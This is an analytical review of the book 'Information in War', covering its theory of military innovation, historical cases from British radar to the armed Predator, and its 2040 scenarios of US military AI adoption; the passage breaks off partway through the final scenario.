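# Information in War: Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo on AI and military battle networks

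## The book and its theory of military innovation

*Information in War* (2022), by Benjamin Jensen, Christopher Whyte and Scott Cuomo, is about how armed forces take up new information technology. Its subject is military innovation, meaning a lasting change in how a force organises itself and fights. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo start from the premise that buying new equipment often produces no such change, and they offer a theory of why. They apply it to four historical cases, which they date between 1902 and 2001: radar, the computerised American air-defence system SAGE, the "revolution in military affairs" that many officers expected from sensors and precision weapons, and the armed Predator drone. The last chapter turns to artificial intelligence, with four scenarios of the US military in 2040.

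Jensen teaches at the Marine Corps University and is an officer in the US Army Reserve. He also works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose *Book Launch* notice (2023) listed him as director of its Futures Lab. Whyte is an assistant professor at Virginia Commonwealth University. Cuomo is a Marine officer who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan and represented the Marine Corps on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Because the Marine Corps appears in the case studies, Jensen and Cuomo were writing partly about their own employer.

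The project began with Cuomo. According to Heather Venable's review of *Information in War* for Air University Press, senior officers asked him in 2015 to review new military AI programmes and work out how they would change warfare. Jensen and Whyte joined later. Reviewers noticed the book's scepticism. *Foreign Affairs* found it "less about the promise of the military uses of AI" than about why the promise may fail. *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, called it a short book that adds up to more than its parts. Georgetown University Press selected both comments as praise for its own page. Venable's review is longer and much more critical of the theory.

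### The earlier article

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo had already expressed much of the worry behind the book in an article, *Algorithms at War*, which *International Studies Review* published online in June 2019 and in print the following year. They asked what AI would do to military power. They accepted that machines able to learn, sense and move could strengthen an armed force, but described two kinds of limit.

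Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo called the first of these integration. Law, the behaviour of adversaries, the habits of each service and the improvisations of individual units shape what a military does with a new tool. They recount that Marine ground units had been filing urgent requests for armed drones since 2004, while the Navy and Marine Corps aviation branches kept resisting them.

The second limit, calculation, concerns judgement. An algorithm that estimates an enemy's strength inherits the simplifications of the people who built it. It may count tanks, when what matters is how many have trained crews and recent repairs. Counting also can't settle the hardest questions. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go to protect its launch sites, and a system that learns from past patterns performs badly in situations with few precedents.

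The article's main warning was that fast AI systems could detach human agency from war. Suppose a system warns that an attack is probably coming. The commander cannot see how the software produced this warning and may not know enough to question it, or may prefer not to because ignoring a plausible warning could look like misconduct. Speed leaves less time for doubt, and automation turns the warning directly into action. A person still holds formal authority, but there has been very little human deliberation. Jensen and colleagues called this a "ghost in the machine" and proposed training for decision makers, clearer accountability and mechanisms of restraint. They judged the institutional setting a more serious risk than any near-term use of the technology itself.

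The article ended with a call for research, including historical cases of transformative technology meeting human institutions, and the book provides four. The article's prediction about drone swarms also anticipates the book's theory. The authors expected swarms to spread faster than deep learning for war planning, because swarms fit procedures that militaries already use for precision strike. All three men also contributed to Baele, Bukhari and colleagues' *AI IR* (2024), a later forum in the same journal as the article.

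### Battle networks

The book centers on the battle network, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and weapons that together turn scattered information into decisions about where to use force. Venable quotes the book's description of fusing "disparate pieces of information" to allocate scarce resources.

The whole network matters more than the sensor, as a simple example shows. Twelve fighter aircraft must protect three coastal towns. The defender does not know the enemy's plans, so four are posted at each town. Then a radar station detects aircraft over the sea, and an observer on a headland counts ten bombers turning north. Both telephone a control room, where the staff (the officers who gather information and coordinate units for a commander) combine the two reports into a single track on a map. The controller sends all twelve fighters to the northern town, so the bombers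 meet three times as many defenders with no increase in the total number of fighters.

A change in organisation can cancel the radar's benefit even if the radar works just as well. If the report travels by courier, or if the controller has no authority over the fighters at the other two towns, the bombers meet four defenders again.

### From Shannon's theorems to military organisations

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo's theory draws on the work of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician and engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon studied how compactly a sender can write messages and how fast those messages can cross an unreliable line.

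Source coding deals with compactness. Sender and receiver agree on a code in advance, with short codewords for common messages and long ones for rare messages. If message i has probability pᵢ, no code that the receiver can decode without error uses fewer binary digits per message, on average, than the entropy of the source:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If an observation post sends one of four reports, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits per report. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average exactly 1.75 digits per report, whereas codewords of equal length would need 2.

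Channel capacity deals with the line. It is the highest rate at which information can cross while the sender keeps errors as rare as desired. For a line that flips each binary digit with probability q, the capacity per digit is

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

If the line corrupts 11 percent of digits, its capacity C is about 0.5. Each digit then carries at most half a bit, so the post needs at least 3.5 digits per report on average. Suitable codes over long blocks can make errors as rare as anyone likes, but only at rates below capacity.

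None of this depends on what the reports mean. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". *Diary of an Orphan*, a Strategy Bridge essay on information in the US military, suggests that this confused later thinking about how information affects the people who receive it.

The book takes both ideas from telephone lines and applies them to armed services. Channel capacity becomes the amount of information that can circulate inside an organisation. Venable quotes the principle behind this, that the "more information in circulation, the higher the potential for change". Information and experiments move freely in an open structure, but old departments or old software can block them in a closed one. Source coding becomes the "schema" through which soldiers make sense of a new technology until it passes into their tacit knowledge, the profession's shared, unwritten assumptions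 about war. The book uses "resonance", which can be high or low, to mean how well a technology fits, or changes, a service's ideas about fighting.

The parallel with Shannon's information theory is an analogy, since the book's theory, as Venable describes it, assigns no probabilities to messages and measures nothing in bits. The two theories also differ in substance. Shannon's capacity is a limit on reliable transmission, and exceeding it causes errors, so more circulation is not always better. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo come close to this point in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023), an excerpt from the book that they adapted for the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, where they note that more information can simply mean the same ideas recirculating. Resonance, moreover, is entirely a matter of meaning, which Shannon left out of his theory.

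Still, the source-coding half of the analogy partly holds, because an efficient code relies on expectations that sender and receiver share. If the war changes and the observation post's four reports now occur with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the reverse of the old order, the old codewords average 2.625 digits per report. A code with no expectations built into it needs only 2. A profession whose shared assumptions suit the previous war may be at a similar disadvantage. But nobody can calculate a service's resonance this way, and the success of Shannon's theorems does not support the theory, which has to be judged on the historical evidence.

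### Four combinations

Two kinds of structure and two levels of resonance make four combinations, and the authors wrote a 2040 scenario for each. The pairing below is an inference. The labels come from Venable's review, while the four excerpts in *War on the Rocks* describe the combinations in ordinary words.

| | High resonance | Low resonance |
|---|---|---|
| **Open structure** | Innovation: new ideas about fighting and new kinds of unit | Experiments that change nothing lasting |
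| **Closed structure** | Stalled reform: new ideas, old organisation | Stagnation |

The stalled-reform cell has the firmest support. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) describe a military in which ideas about change are circulating, money is available and innovators run local experiments, yet divisions, large staffs and career paths stay the same, so new equipment goes into old units. They compare this to armies between the world wars that gave tanks to infantry platoons when they could have created armoured formations. Venable reports the same mechanism from the theory chapter, where existing organisational design can block innovation even when resonance is high.

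With an open structure and low resonance, the obstacle is how the service thinks rather than how it is organised. The bureaucracy adapts, creating experimental units and promoting the officers who lead them. But each experiment ends up refining tactics that the service already prefers, and doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, does not change. Jensen and colleagues consider this path less likely than the first. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023) gives the combination of both obstacles a "non-zero chance" and presents it as a premortem, an exercise in imagining failure to prevent it.

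Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte (2023) make their strongest claim about the remaining cell. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV*, they argue that military reform will embrace AI only if people champion both new ways of thinking about war and entirely new organisational designs. This makes both conditions necessary but does not make them sufficient, and the same excerpt also calls for civilian leaders with strategic vision and for engineers and soldiers eager to experiment.

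The scheme has two problems. First, its axes are not independent. Jensen and colleagues propose to cure old ideas by opening military debate to civilian scientists, academics, allies and concerned citizens. If openness produces resonance, the open, low-resonance cell is a stage that services pass through, and the theory has one cause rather than two. Second, the table defines success as deep adoption. No cell covers a military that reorganises itself thoroughly around AI and fights worse, or more dangerously, as a result. *Algorithms at War* warned that rapid, uncoordinated adoption could have this result.

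### Objections to the theory

Venable complains that the difference between high and low resonance could be clearer, and advises readers to look at the key findings near the end of the book before starting the cases.

The problem lies in the theory as well as its exposition. Jensen and colleagues say that new concepts should "resonate with — or change" the views that services have of themselves, but fitting an idea is nearly the opposite of overturning it. Suppose an air force devoted to dogfighting buys AI to win more dogfights. On one reading, resonance is high because the technology fits the prevailing idea, yet the book uses exactly this kind of programme to illustrate the failure of ideas. On the other reading, high resonance means that ideas about war have changed, but that change is already part of the innovation that resonance should explain.

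Venable's other objection is to the conclusion that military AI will do best where diverse military and civilian groups can experiment and challenge prevailing ideas. She points out that hardly anyone would defend the opposite view, that technology succeeds where small, isolated groups can do neither.

She is right about the converse as she states it, but there is a serious argument against the book. A battle network needs common standards, and someone has to impose them. Too many free experiments can leave a force with sensors and weapons that cannot exchange data. Jensen and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all services and allies. They fear that the whole wave of experiments could fizzle out if each service backs its own solution. The two-by-two table does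 not account for that kind of failure. Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* deals with it more directly, by asking how organisations can combine management from the top with adaptation from below. In an interview with the University of Toronto's Munk School, Lindsay said that no single solution suits every problem, since what works for planning a nuclear war does not work in counter-terrorism. If so, the right amount of openness depends on the task, which could conflict with the book's conclusion.

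### Testing it

*Information in War* treats both conditions as necessary, so one well-documented exception would weaken its theory. The exception would be a closed service that reorganised around a technology contradicting ideas it was attached to, and kept the change. An open and receptive service where nothing happened would weaken the theory less. A historian could also challenge the theory by showing that a third factor drives innovation. For example, fear of imminent attack might both loosen a bureaucracy and change officers' minds, in which case openness and resonance would be effects of the threat.

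Any such test requires scores that a researcher can assign before knowing the outcome. This looks feasible for openness. A researcher could count the outside scientists with access to an experiment, measure how long a unit waits for approval of a request, or follow the careers of officers who publish dissenting articles. Resonance is harder to score, but readers who do not know the outcome could code manuals, war-college essays and exercise reports from the years before a technology arrived.

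Jensen and colleagues also tell readers to look for new command arrangements, entirely new formations and, in the second excerpt, concepts that force the Army and the Marine Corps to rewrite their core manuals. These are sensible signs that innovation has occurred, but using them to measure its causes would make the theory true by definition.

British radar shows how easily a case can be scored to fit its known outcome. In their optimistic scenario, Cuomo and colleagues grant that prevailing views in Britain ran against radar, with faith in the bomber dominant into the mid-1930s. Resonance was low judged by those views, but high judged by the small circle of scientists and officials who backed radar. Cuomo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating prevailing views as irrelevant wherever an institution can cultivate creative thinking and link key people, which in effect lets openness overrule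 resonance. Openness raises a similar problem in the SAGE chapter. Venable objects that the authors assert that the Air Force must have been more open to new missions because it was a new service, but give no compelling evidence that it was.

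## Four historical cases, from radar to the armed Predator

### Radar in three countries

The radar chapter of *Information in War* covers the technology's development in Britain, France and the United States from 1902 to 1941. Engineers in all three countries had detected aircraft by radio before the spring of 1935, but only Britain had a battle network ready by 1940.

Britain was the last of the three to start. Darricau and Blanchard (2020), in *Histoire du radar dans le monde puis en France*, date the start of its effort to January 1935, when the Air Ministry set up a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard to look for new ideas in air defence. The committee consulted Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory, who proposed radio detection. On 26 February a bomber flew through the beam of the radio transmitter at Daventry, and Watson-Watt's equipment detected it at 8 miles.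 The test persuaded Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, and Watson-Watt received a free hand and all the money he wanted. In December the ministry decided to build five stations around the Thames estuary. By April 1939 there were eighteen stations, known as Chain Home.

The stations were crude. Watson-Watt had no time to develop new components, so he used long wavelengths that engineers already knew how to generate, and these needed transmitter masts 110 metres high. Distance was easy to measure, because a radio pulse travels at the speed of light and an echo that returns after 667 microseconds must come from 100 kilometres away. Direction was much harder to measure, and Darricau and Blanchard put the accuracy at about 12 degrees, which at 100 kilometres could place a bomber 21 kilometres from its true position.

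The organisation behind the stations made up for much of this. Each station telephoned its readings to a filter room, where staff compared them with readings from neighbouring stations. Accurate distances from two stations can fix an aircraft's position even if both directions are poor, because the aircraft must be where the arcs drawn at those distances cross. The stations faced out to sea, so observers on the ground tracked the raiders inland and telephoned their own reports. Controllers in the operations rooms then chose which squadrons to send and directed them by radio.

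The Royal Air Force (RAF) rehearsed this before most of the stations existed. In trials at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936, controllers practised interceptions using position reports of the kind that radar would later supply. Tizard gave them a quick rule: draw a line from the fighter to the bomber, measure the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and send the fighter off at the same angle from its own end. If both aircraft flew at the same speed, they would meet at the tip of an isosceles triangle. That year Dowding, an early backer of the research, took command of the fighter force that would use it.

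Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo treat Britain as the model of innovation, with an open structure and high resonance. Cuomo and colleagues credit the politicians Stanley Baldwin and, later, Winston Churchill, along with Tizard, Watson-Watt and the ministry scientist H.E. Wimperis. All of them saw that existing tools and strategies were failing. Venable's Air University Press review quotes the book on a "tightknit cohort of persons with a collective vision" that flourished because institutions were malleable.

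British radar fits awkwardly with the principle that more information in circulation means more potential for change, because it was developed in secret. Watson-Watt's team worked on a deserted stretch of the Suffolk coast, and most of the RAF knew nothing about it. A few scientists had direct access to the commanders who would use their work, but that is a narrow kind of openness. The case suggests that a small, closed group can innovate well if its members are free to experiment.

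A French engineer, Pierre David, had the idea earlier. He worked at a national radio laboratory under joint civilian and military supervision, and in 1927 he tried to detect aircraft by the electrical noise of their engines. Shielding the engines would defeat this method, so in 1928, Darricau and Blanchard recount, he proposed aiming a beam of short waves at aircraft to make them emit radio signals. Little happened until 1934, when the War Ministry ordered a study after American engineers had published findings on the same effect. Trials near Paris in the summer of 1935 recorded aircraft passing more than 500 times. The general who inspected France's anti-aircraft defences called the method the solution for the future.

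Jensen and colleagues use France to illustrate a bureaucracy that is willing to experiment but held back by old ideas. They say that France could not settle on a single line of development or fit radar into its ideas about fighting, and that researchers left for private industry. This partly fits the evidence, since most air force officers kept defending acoustic detection, which meant listening for engines. But from 1931 David also faced an organisational obstacle, a laboratory director who preferred much shorter wavelengths and discouraged his work. The general's enthusiasm also suggests that not all senior officers were hostile to radar.

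David's equipment was also less useful than Watson-Watt's. His "electromagnetic barrier" placed a transmitter and a receiver some distance apart, and an aircraft crossing between them disturbed the signal. The crossing registered at once, but a specialist team could take up to an hour and a half to work out the aircraft's course, speed and height. In that time a bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour would have covered 450 kilometres, so even a more receptive air force could not have used the information to direct fighters.

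The United States had better technology than either. Darricau and Blanchard trace American work to 1922, when engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory noticed the effect. They credit the laboratory with choosing pulses in March 1934, before Tizard's committee existed. In 1938, the laboratory's prototype detected aircraft up to 180 kilometres away. The Army's Signal Corps developed its own sets, and the two laboratories increasingly competed instead of cooperating.

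On 7 December 1941 one of the Army's new SCR-270 radars picked up the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor from nearly 200 kilometres away. The operators telephoned the information centre, where the officer on duty assumed they had seen American bombers due from California. Darricau and Blanchard do not blame the radar, since the Americans had not yet learned how to use it. Hawaii had sensors, telephones, a control room and fighters, but no practised staff to connect them. Distance is a simpler explanation for the lack of practice than the closed structure that the rivalry suggests. No foreign bomber of the 1930s could have flown from its own country to an American city, so the Army had less reason than the RAF to rehearse.

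Venable finds the account of the technology clear and interesting but says the people sometimes get lost in it. This is a weakness in a chapter whose theory is about people and institutions and which has 43 pages to describe them.

### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) used a computer to do the work of the filter room. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American planners began to fear a mass bomber raid that would overwhelm people plotting aircraft by hand. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using Whirlwind, a computer that began as a Navy flight simulator project. In April 1951, Whirlwind guided an aircraft to a test interception.

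In the finished system, radar stations sent digital reports over telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer there merged the reports from different radars into tracks and compared them with known flight plans to help identify unknown aircraft. Operators watched the tracks on screens and selected one by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at it. They decided which aircraft to treat as hostile and which weapons to send, and the computer calculated the weapons' course.

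This calculation is the general form of Tizard's triangle. If the bomber is at position b with velocity v, and a fighter at position f flies at speed s, they can meet at the earliest time t that satisfies

|b + vt − f| = st

Suppose the bomber is 100 kilometres east of the fighter and flying north at 600 kilometres an hour, and the fighter can fly at 1,000. They can meet after seven and a half minutes, 75 kilometres north of the bomber's starting point. A controller could calculate this interception for one pair of aircraft, but SAGE did so for many at once and repeated the calculations as the tracks changed.

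According to Venable, *Information in War* describes SAGE as the first digital battle network, in which people oversaw a system that could identify aircraft and send others to intercept them. The book presents SAGE as a success, with an open structure because the Air Force was a new service (independent since 1947) and high resonance because SAGE confirmed existing ideas about directing interceptors from the ground.

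Venable's complaint about the lack of evidence for this openness is fair, though a chapter of about twelve and a half pages had little room for any. There is some evidence, since the Air Force took its central idea from civilian scientists at MIT and until 1953 also paid for a rival system at the University of Michigan. But the generals who dominated the service had made their careers in bombers and preferred to spend money on attack. Venable expects readers who know the literature on these leaders to be unconvinced.

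If she is right, SAGE could become a counterexample, because a service that was attached to bombing and not especially open would have built a vast defensive network anyway, under pressure from scientists, politicians and fear of Soviet bombs. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo could answer that the relevant ideas were those of the air-defence officers, who already believed in ground control, but this answer raises the same scoring problem as British radar.

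The chapter covers 1948 to 1956, but the first direction centre did not become operational until 1958. By then the Soviet Union had tested a ballistic missile that no interceptor could stop. The case therefore shows that the Air Force adopted a computerised network, but not how well the network would have worked in a war.

### The Army and the Marine Corps after the Cold War

The third case, the revolution in military affairs (RMA) of 1980 to 2000, did not centre on a single machine. According to Venable, the book argues that information made precision strike more important than massed formations. It also credits the RMA to "transnational, cross-service networks" of officials who debated and combined ideas over many years, rather than mainly to the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon think tank, as is commonly believed. Venable finds this compelling but suggests joint all-domain command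 and control as a possible counterexample, because it arguably began with a white paper by just two services, the Army and the Marine Corps.

General Gordon Sullivan, the Army's chief of staff from 1991 to 1995, wanted to digitise the force. Vehicles would carry computers that reported their positions over a radio network, so that every commander could see the same map of friendly units and known enemies. Sullivan set up experiments outside the ordinary planning system and in 1994 began Force XXI, a programme to redesign the Army around this equipment. A digitised brigade fought a large trial in the Californian desert in 1997, after he retired.

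Jensen and colleagues use this case to show how a closed structure can hold back good ideas. Sullivan tried to change the bureaucracy but could not overcome entrenched interests. He also had to find rapidly deployable forces for Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans while designing new kinds of unit. They say change took another generation.

The second difficulty weakens the first. An army that is short of troops and busy abroad may keep its old formations because it will need them soon, however open its headquarters are. The active Army also shrank by more than a quarter during Sullivan's four years. If the change did arrive a generation later, the case may show only that large armies reorganise slowly.

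General Charles Krulak commanded the Marine Corps from 1995 to 1999. Venable says the Corps rejected much of what the Army embraced, and she considers this contrast one of the chapter's strengths. The Marines' main manual described war as a violent clash between human wills, which left little room for the idea that sensors would make the battlefield transparent. Krulak expected fighting in crowded cities, where a young corporal might hand out food on one street and be under fire on the next. He put his effort into training junior leaders.

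This case is hard to place in the table. Resonance was low, but the Corps allowed experiments. Krulak founded a Warfighting Laboratory in 1995, and two years later it tested small teams that used handheld computers to call for fire from a distance. The case seems to combine an open structure with low resonance, which Jensen and colleagues illustrate with France.

The book also seems to criticize Krulak for his priorities. Venable quotes its judgement that he was "more attentive to building a force capable of adapting" than to integrating RMA technologies, and remarks that this reads like an accidental compliment. Her objection reveals a gap in the theory. A table that equates adoption with success counts it as a failure when a service rejects a technology, even for good reasons. Within a few years of Krulak's retirement, Marines were fighting in Iraqi cities under much the conditions he had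 described.

Venable also says the chapter fits poorly with the others. The authors concede that change in this period was more evolutionary than revolutionary, and they do not explain clearly how the digital battle network developed between SAGE and the RMA. That missing history includes the arrival of the microprocessor and satellite navigation, which both Sullivan's plans and the Predator required.

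### Arming the Predator

The MQ-1 Predator started as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. It first flew in 1994, and American forces used it over Bosnia the following year. It could circle for most of a day and send back live video, and a satellite link let its crew control it from beyond the horizon.

The Predator became a weapon in stages. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the Air Force fitted it with a laser so the crew could mark targets for bombs dropped by other aircraft. In 2000 General John Jumper, who commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft in the United States, pressed for a missile on the Predator itself. That autumn an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan filmed a man whom analysts believed to be Osama bin Laden. The available weapons were cruise missiles at sea, which would have taken hours to prepare and arrive. In February 2001 a test Predator hit a parked tank in Nevada with a Hellfire,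 an anti-tank missile designed for helicopters. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October.

Arming the Predator let the same crew find a target, strike it and watch the result. These steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, had previously involved separate units. The network also let crews work far from the war. In late 2001, pilots near Washington flew aircraft over Afghanistan through a transatlantic cable to a ground station in Germany and a satellite link from there. Commanders and analysts elsewhere watched the same video.

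In Venable's summary of the book's explanation, demand from senior leaders came together with people who understood information technology, which required a "diverse set of connections across the defense establishment". The case is another success for openness and resonance, although the chapter also discusses cultural blind spots among Air Force and Marine aviators.

She objects that the chapter presents the arming of the Predator as a mystery, when the story is well known, and that it concentrates on the aircraft and neglects the global battle network it is supposed to explain. She also points out that about 40 percent of its sources are a single book, Richard Whittle's *Predator: The Secret Origins of the Drone Revolution*. This last point matters most for the theory. Whittle's book is a narrative history of the inventors, officers and officials who made the programme work. A chapter that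 relies so heavily on it is likely to find that well-connected individuals caused the innovation, because Whittle has already selected and arranged the events around them.

Earlier drones would make a useful comparison with the armed Predator. Jensen and colleagues mention a rich and underreported prehistory of drones that failed to change the image of battle as a human endeavour. The United States flew thousands of reconnaissance drone missions during the Vietnam War and fired a guided missile from a drone in a 1971 test, then largely abandoned the field. Under their theory, the causes would be pilots' attitudes and service bureaucracy. But operators in 1971 also lacked satellite navigation and satellite links that could carry live video across the world. A historian would have to separate the effects of technology and organisation before crediting organisation for the Predator's success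 in 2001.

### Lindsay's explanation

Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) also covers the Battle of Britain and the drone campaigns and sorts its cases into a two-by-two table, but it uses different axes. Grossman describes them in *Book Review*, in her introduction to a roundtable on Lindsay's work. One axis is whether the problem outside the organisation is constrained (stable and well defined) or unconstrained. The other is whether the solution inside it is institutionalised, with fixed procedures, or organic, with users improvising. Performance is good when fixed procedures are used for constrained problems and improvisation for unconstrained ones.

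Lindsay credits Fighter Command's success to decades of preparation, a well-institutionalised system and the geographical advantage of defence. The Luftwaffe had the harder task of attacking and suffered from bureaucratic problems of its own. The British had planned to fight the last war, and the German attack fitted that plan. *Information in War* treats old ideas as something for innovators to overcome, but Lindsay sees the old idea of defending London with observers, telephones and fighters as an asset, because the problem had not changed much since 1918. Susan Landau mentions in the roundtable that there were 1,000 observation points and thousands of people on the ground, all of whom had to report in the same way. That discipline was probably more useful in 1940 than freedom to experiment.

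The two accounts are partly compatible, since a small, flexible group could design the system in 1935 and a rigid organisation could run it five years later. But Jensen and his co-authors' theory describes only the design stage, and a military that stayed just as open afterwards might run its network badly.

The disagreement is sharper over the Predator. Lindsay describes the armed version as a "workaround of military bureaucracy". People usually work around an organisation because its normal channels are closed. If Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo counted these informal connections as openness, a bureaucracy would become open whenever someone managed to evade it, and no successful innovation could contradict their theory.

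Lindsay also continues the story past 2001, where the book's chapter ends at the moment of success. Improvised coordination led to some tragic errors. The Obama administration added layers of oversight to control them, and the Trump administration cut back that oversight, inadvertently raising the rate of civilian casualties. In his account, the system became steadily more complex without producing a lasting decisive advantage.

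### Can four cases support the theory?

Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-9*, discussed the same problem in Lindsay's work. Stephen Biddle could not tell whether the four cases were meant to test the theory or illustrate it, and noted that a test must meet much stricter requirements. Myriam Dunn Cavelty objected that Lindsay had chosen cases by their outcomes, so they could only reinforce his framework. Lindsay replied that his method, based largely on observation from inside military units, was good for building a theory, but that controlled comparison or statistics would be better for testing one.

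By that standard *Information in War* has an advantage. Derek Reveron, another contributor to the roundtable that Grossman introduced, regretted that Lindsay's later cases had no contrast like the one between the RAF and the Luftwaffe. Two of the four chapters by Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo have one. The radar chapter compares three countries, and the RMA chapter compares two services under the same government. The book therefore has about seven cases, including failures.

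Seven cases are still few for testing a theory with two interacting causes, especially when a rival explanation, fear of attack, does almost as well. Britain in 1935, the Air Force after the Soviet bomb and the Predator's backers in 2001 all faced an urgent threat, and all innovated. The United States before Pearl Harbor and the Army and Marine Corps of the 1990s felt much safer and did not innovate. France is the exception, because it had at least as much to fear from Germany as Britain did but failed to innovate. The claim that organisation and ideas matter independently of threat therefore depends heavily on France, where the evidence points to both organisational and intellectual obstacles, and also to unsuitable equipment.

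The selection of cases is also a problem. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that failures outnumber successes, yet they compare neither SAGE nor the Predator with a similar programme that failed. The combination of closed structure and low resonance has no clear historical case. In their article on that combination, they point to the earlier drones and to the "death rays" that several powers pursued between the wars. Death rays are poor evidence because they failed for reasons of physics that no reform of a ministry could have overcome.

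The cases show that armed forces with similar technology can get very different results, and the radar chapter shows in some detail how organisation contributed. But they cannot establish that openness and resonance are both necessary. That would require a larger set of programmes, including obscure failures.

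## Four scenarios for the US military in 2040

The last chapter of *Information in War* presents the theory's four combinations of structure and resonance as four short stories. Each follows a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, on the way to work one morning in 2040. News headlines and a congressional report describe how the military's adoption of AI has gone, and the chairman's memories explain why. A commentary after each story identifies the historical case behind it.

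*War on the Rocks* published its versions between July and November 2023. These texts were revised after the book came out in October 2022, since one chairman remembers the Wagner Group's mutiny of June 2023 and the last commentary discusses Replicator, a drone programme that the Pentagon announced that August.

Some headlines recur across the scenarios with changes. In "Fragmented Development", an Air Force colonel faces questions over an experiment with drone swarms that challenges the design of fighter squadrons. In "Stagnation", a general stops a swarm experiment. This repetition makes the scenarios a little like a controlled experiment in which similar technology arrives in different institutions.

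### Fragmented Development

In this scenario, the Pentagon has money and innovators but keeps its old hierarchy. New algorithms speed up old staff procedures a little, and each further investment brings a smaller gain. Jensen and colleagues blame this partly on retired colonels who now work as civilian officials and protect the system that promoted them. Younger officers don't change the system either. They have used computers all their lives without understanding them well, so they assume that software will improve any organisation, including the military, where they hope to be promoted.

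The chairman is an intelligence officer who spent much of her career leading coding teams. When she arrives at the Pentagon, she learns that the headquarters of the 101st Airborne Division is in Africa, running a training mission and supporting the hunt for a small armed group. She remembers doing the same job in the Middle East with a few CIA operatives and special forces soldiers. Then the commandant of the Marine Corps sends her a message about the importance of large infantry formations. She takes it as a threat because his supporters could flood Congress with bot-assisted demands for her resignation.

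The division headquarters is the story's most useful detail because it shows the drawbacks of an unreformed organisation, but it is also easy to criticise. Traditional generals in the story argue that large staffs are vital for coordinating forces in combat. The pursuit of one small group can't prove them wrong, because a division headquarters exists to control more than ten thousand soldiers in a major war, and the story doesn't include a major war.

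The scenario draws on General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the Army in the 1990s, which the chairman is hearing about on a podcast. She concludes that she must weigh the speed of reform against the opposition it provokes, and that she will probably stall as he did.

### Wild Goose Chases

In this scenario, the bureaucracy allows new units to form, but they only perfect tactics that each service already prefers. For example, the Navy still wants to fight fleet battles, now with partly crewed ships, and the Army uses hypersonic missiles as very long-range artillery. The chairman reads more articles about training algorithms to think like Napoleon than about new ways to plan a campaign.

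She also recalls a Marine Corps contest in which an old sergeant and an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks towards a goal, had to recognise and solve tactical problems. The agent was faster, but the commander of the experimental unit reported that it couldn't see fighting spirit or promote a warrior ethos. The chairman thinks this is probably true but only partly relevant. Her own digital assistant saves her hours a day, even though it talks too much.

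The contest believably shows how an organisation can run an experiment and then dismiss the result by changing the criterion. But the only result in the story is speed. A sceptical Marine could fairly ask whether the agent's solutions were as good as the sergeant's, which is a much better objection than the one about ethos.

The story is modeled on French radar between the wars, and in it the chairman has promised a friend that she will read a dissertation on the engineer Pierre David. The parallel is loose because David's equipment was too slow to direct fighters, while the AI of 2040 mostly works. The failure in the story is therefore due more to old ideas than the French failure was.

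The story also leaves unclear whether this weakens the United States strategically. Its armed forces are wasting hundreds of billions of dollars, but militaries everywhere share the attachment to long-range precision strike, and even North Korea can hit a moving tank more than 1,000 kilometres away. If all its rivals are refining the same old idea, the United States may be poorer without being weaker relative to them.

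### Stagnation

The chairman in the third story is one of the people blocking reform. He drives himself to work in an antique sports car while his digital assistant, Chesty, reads him the news in the voice of a Marine from the Second World War. He belongs to the "Clausewitzian Third Wave", a leaderless movement of officers who see war as an unchanging human struggle. The movement is named after the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz.

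These officers began their careers chasing insurgents who disappeared into villages, which left them doubting that technology could change much. As they rose, they used online forums and contacts in Congress to defeat civilian reformers. They went along with AI trials because they brought in money. Tradition also shaped what the services bought. They designed vehicles around the customary size of an infantry squad, and their insistence on a human in the cockpit made aircraft more expensive.

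As a young captain, the chairman watched one of his Marines defeat an automated sentry by creeping up on it with a tortoise shell in front of his face. The sentry misidentified him as an endangered species and signaled all the other sentries to stand down.

Jensen and colleagues have written him as an obstacle, but he makes some good points. Old contracts and legal rules keep data away from the people training algorithms. Battlefield networks are slower than civilian ones. Image-recognition software needs pictures of enemy vehicles from every angle and in all weathers. A more open organisation could rewrite the contracts, but it would find it harder to give a frontline unit the bandwidth of an American city. Some of his reasons for doubting AI would remain after the reforms the book recommends.

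This scenario has the weakest historical basis, because the commentary doesn't examine any of its models, the failed drones and "death rays", in detail.

### Promise Fulfilled

In the optimistic scenario, a foreign threat prompts reform. Cuomo and colleagues imagine a Russia that loses its war in Ukraine and turns to covert attacks on Europe. It spreads deepfakes, sabotages utilities through cyberattacks, and sends disguised soldiers to arm dissidents in Estonia and Lithuania. The previous chairman calls for AI systems that can deter such attacks. Officers, scientists and engineers respond, and special committees pick their best ideas.

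By 2035 facial recognition is exposing the disguised soldiers. Drone swarms send data to NATO commands, which automatically dispatch uncrewed aircraft to intercept Russian intrusions into allied airspace. Other AI systems counter disinformation. Moscow falls back on energy blackmail and nuclear posturing, with less and less success.

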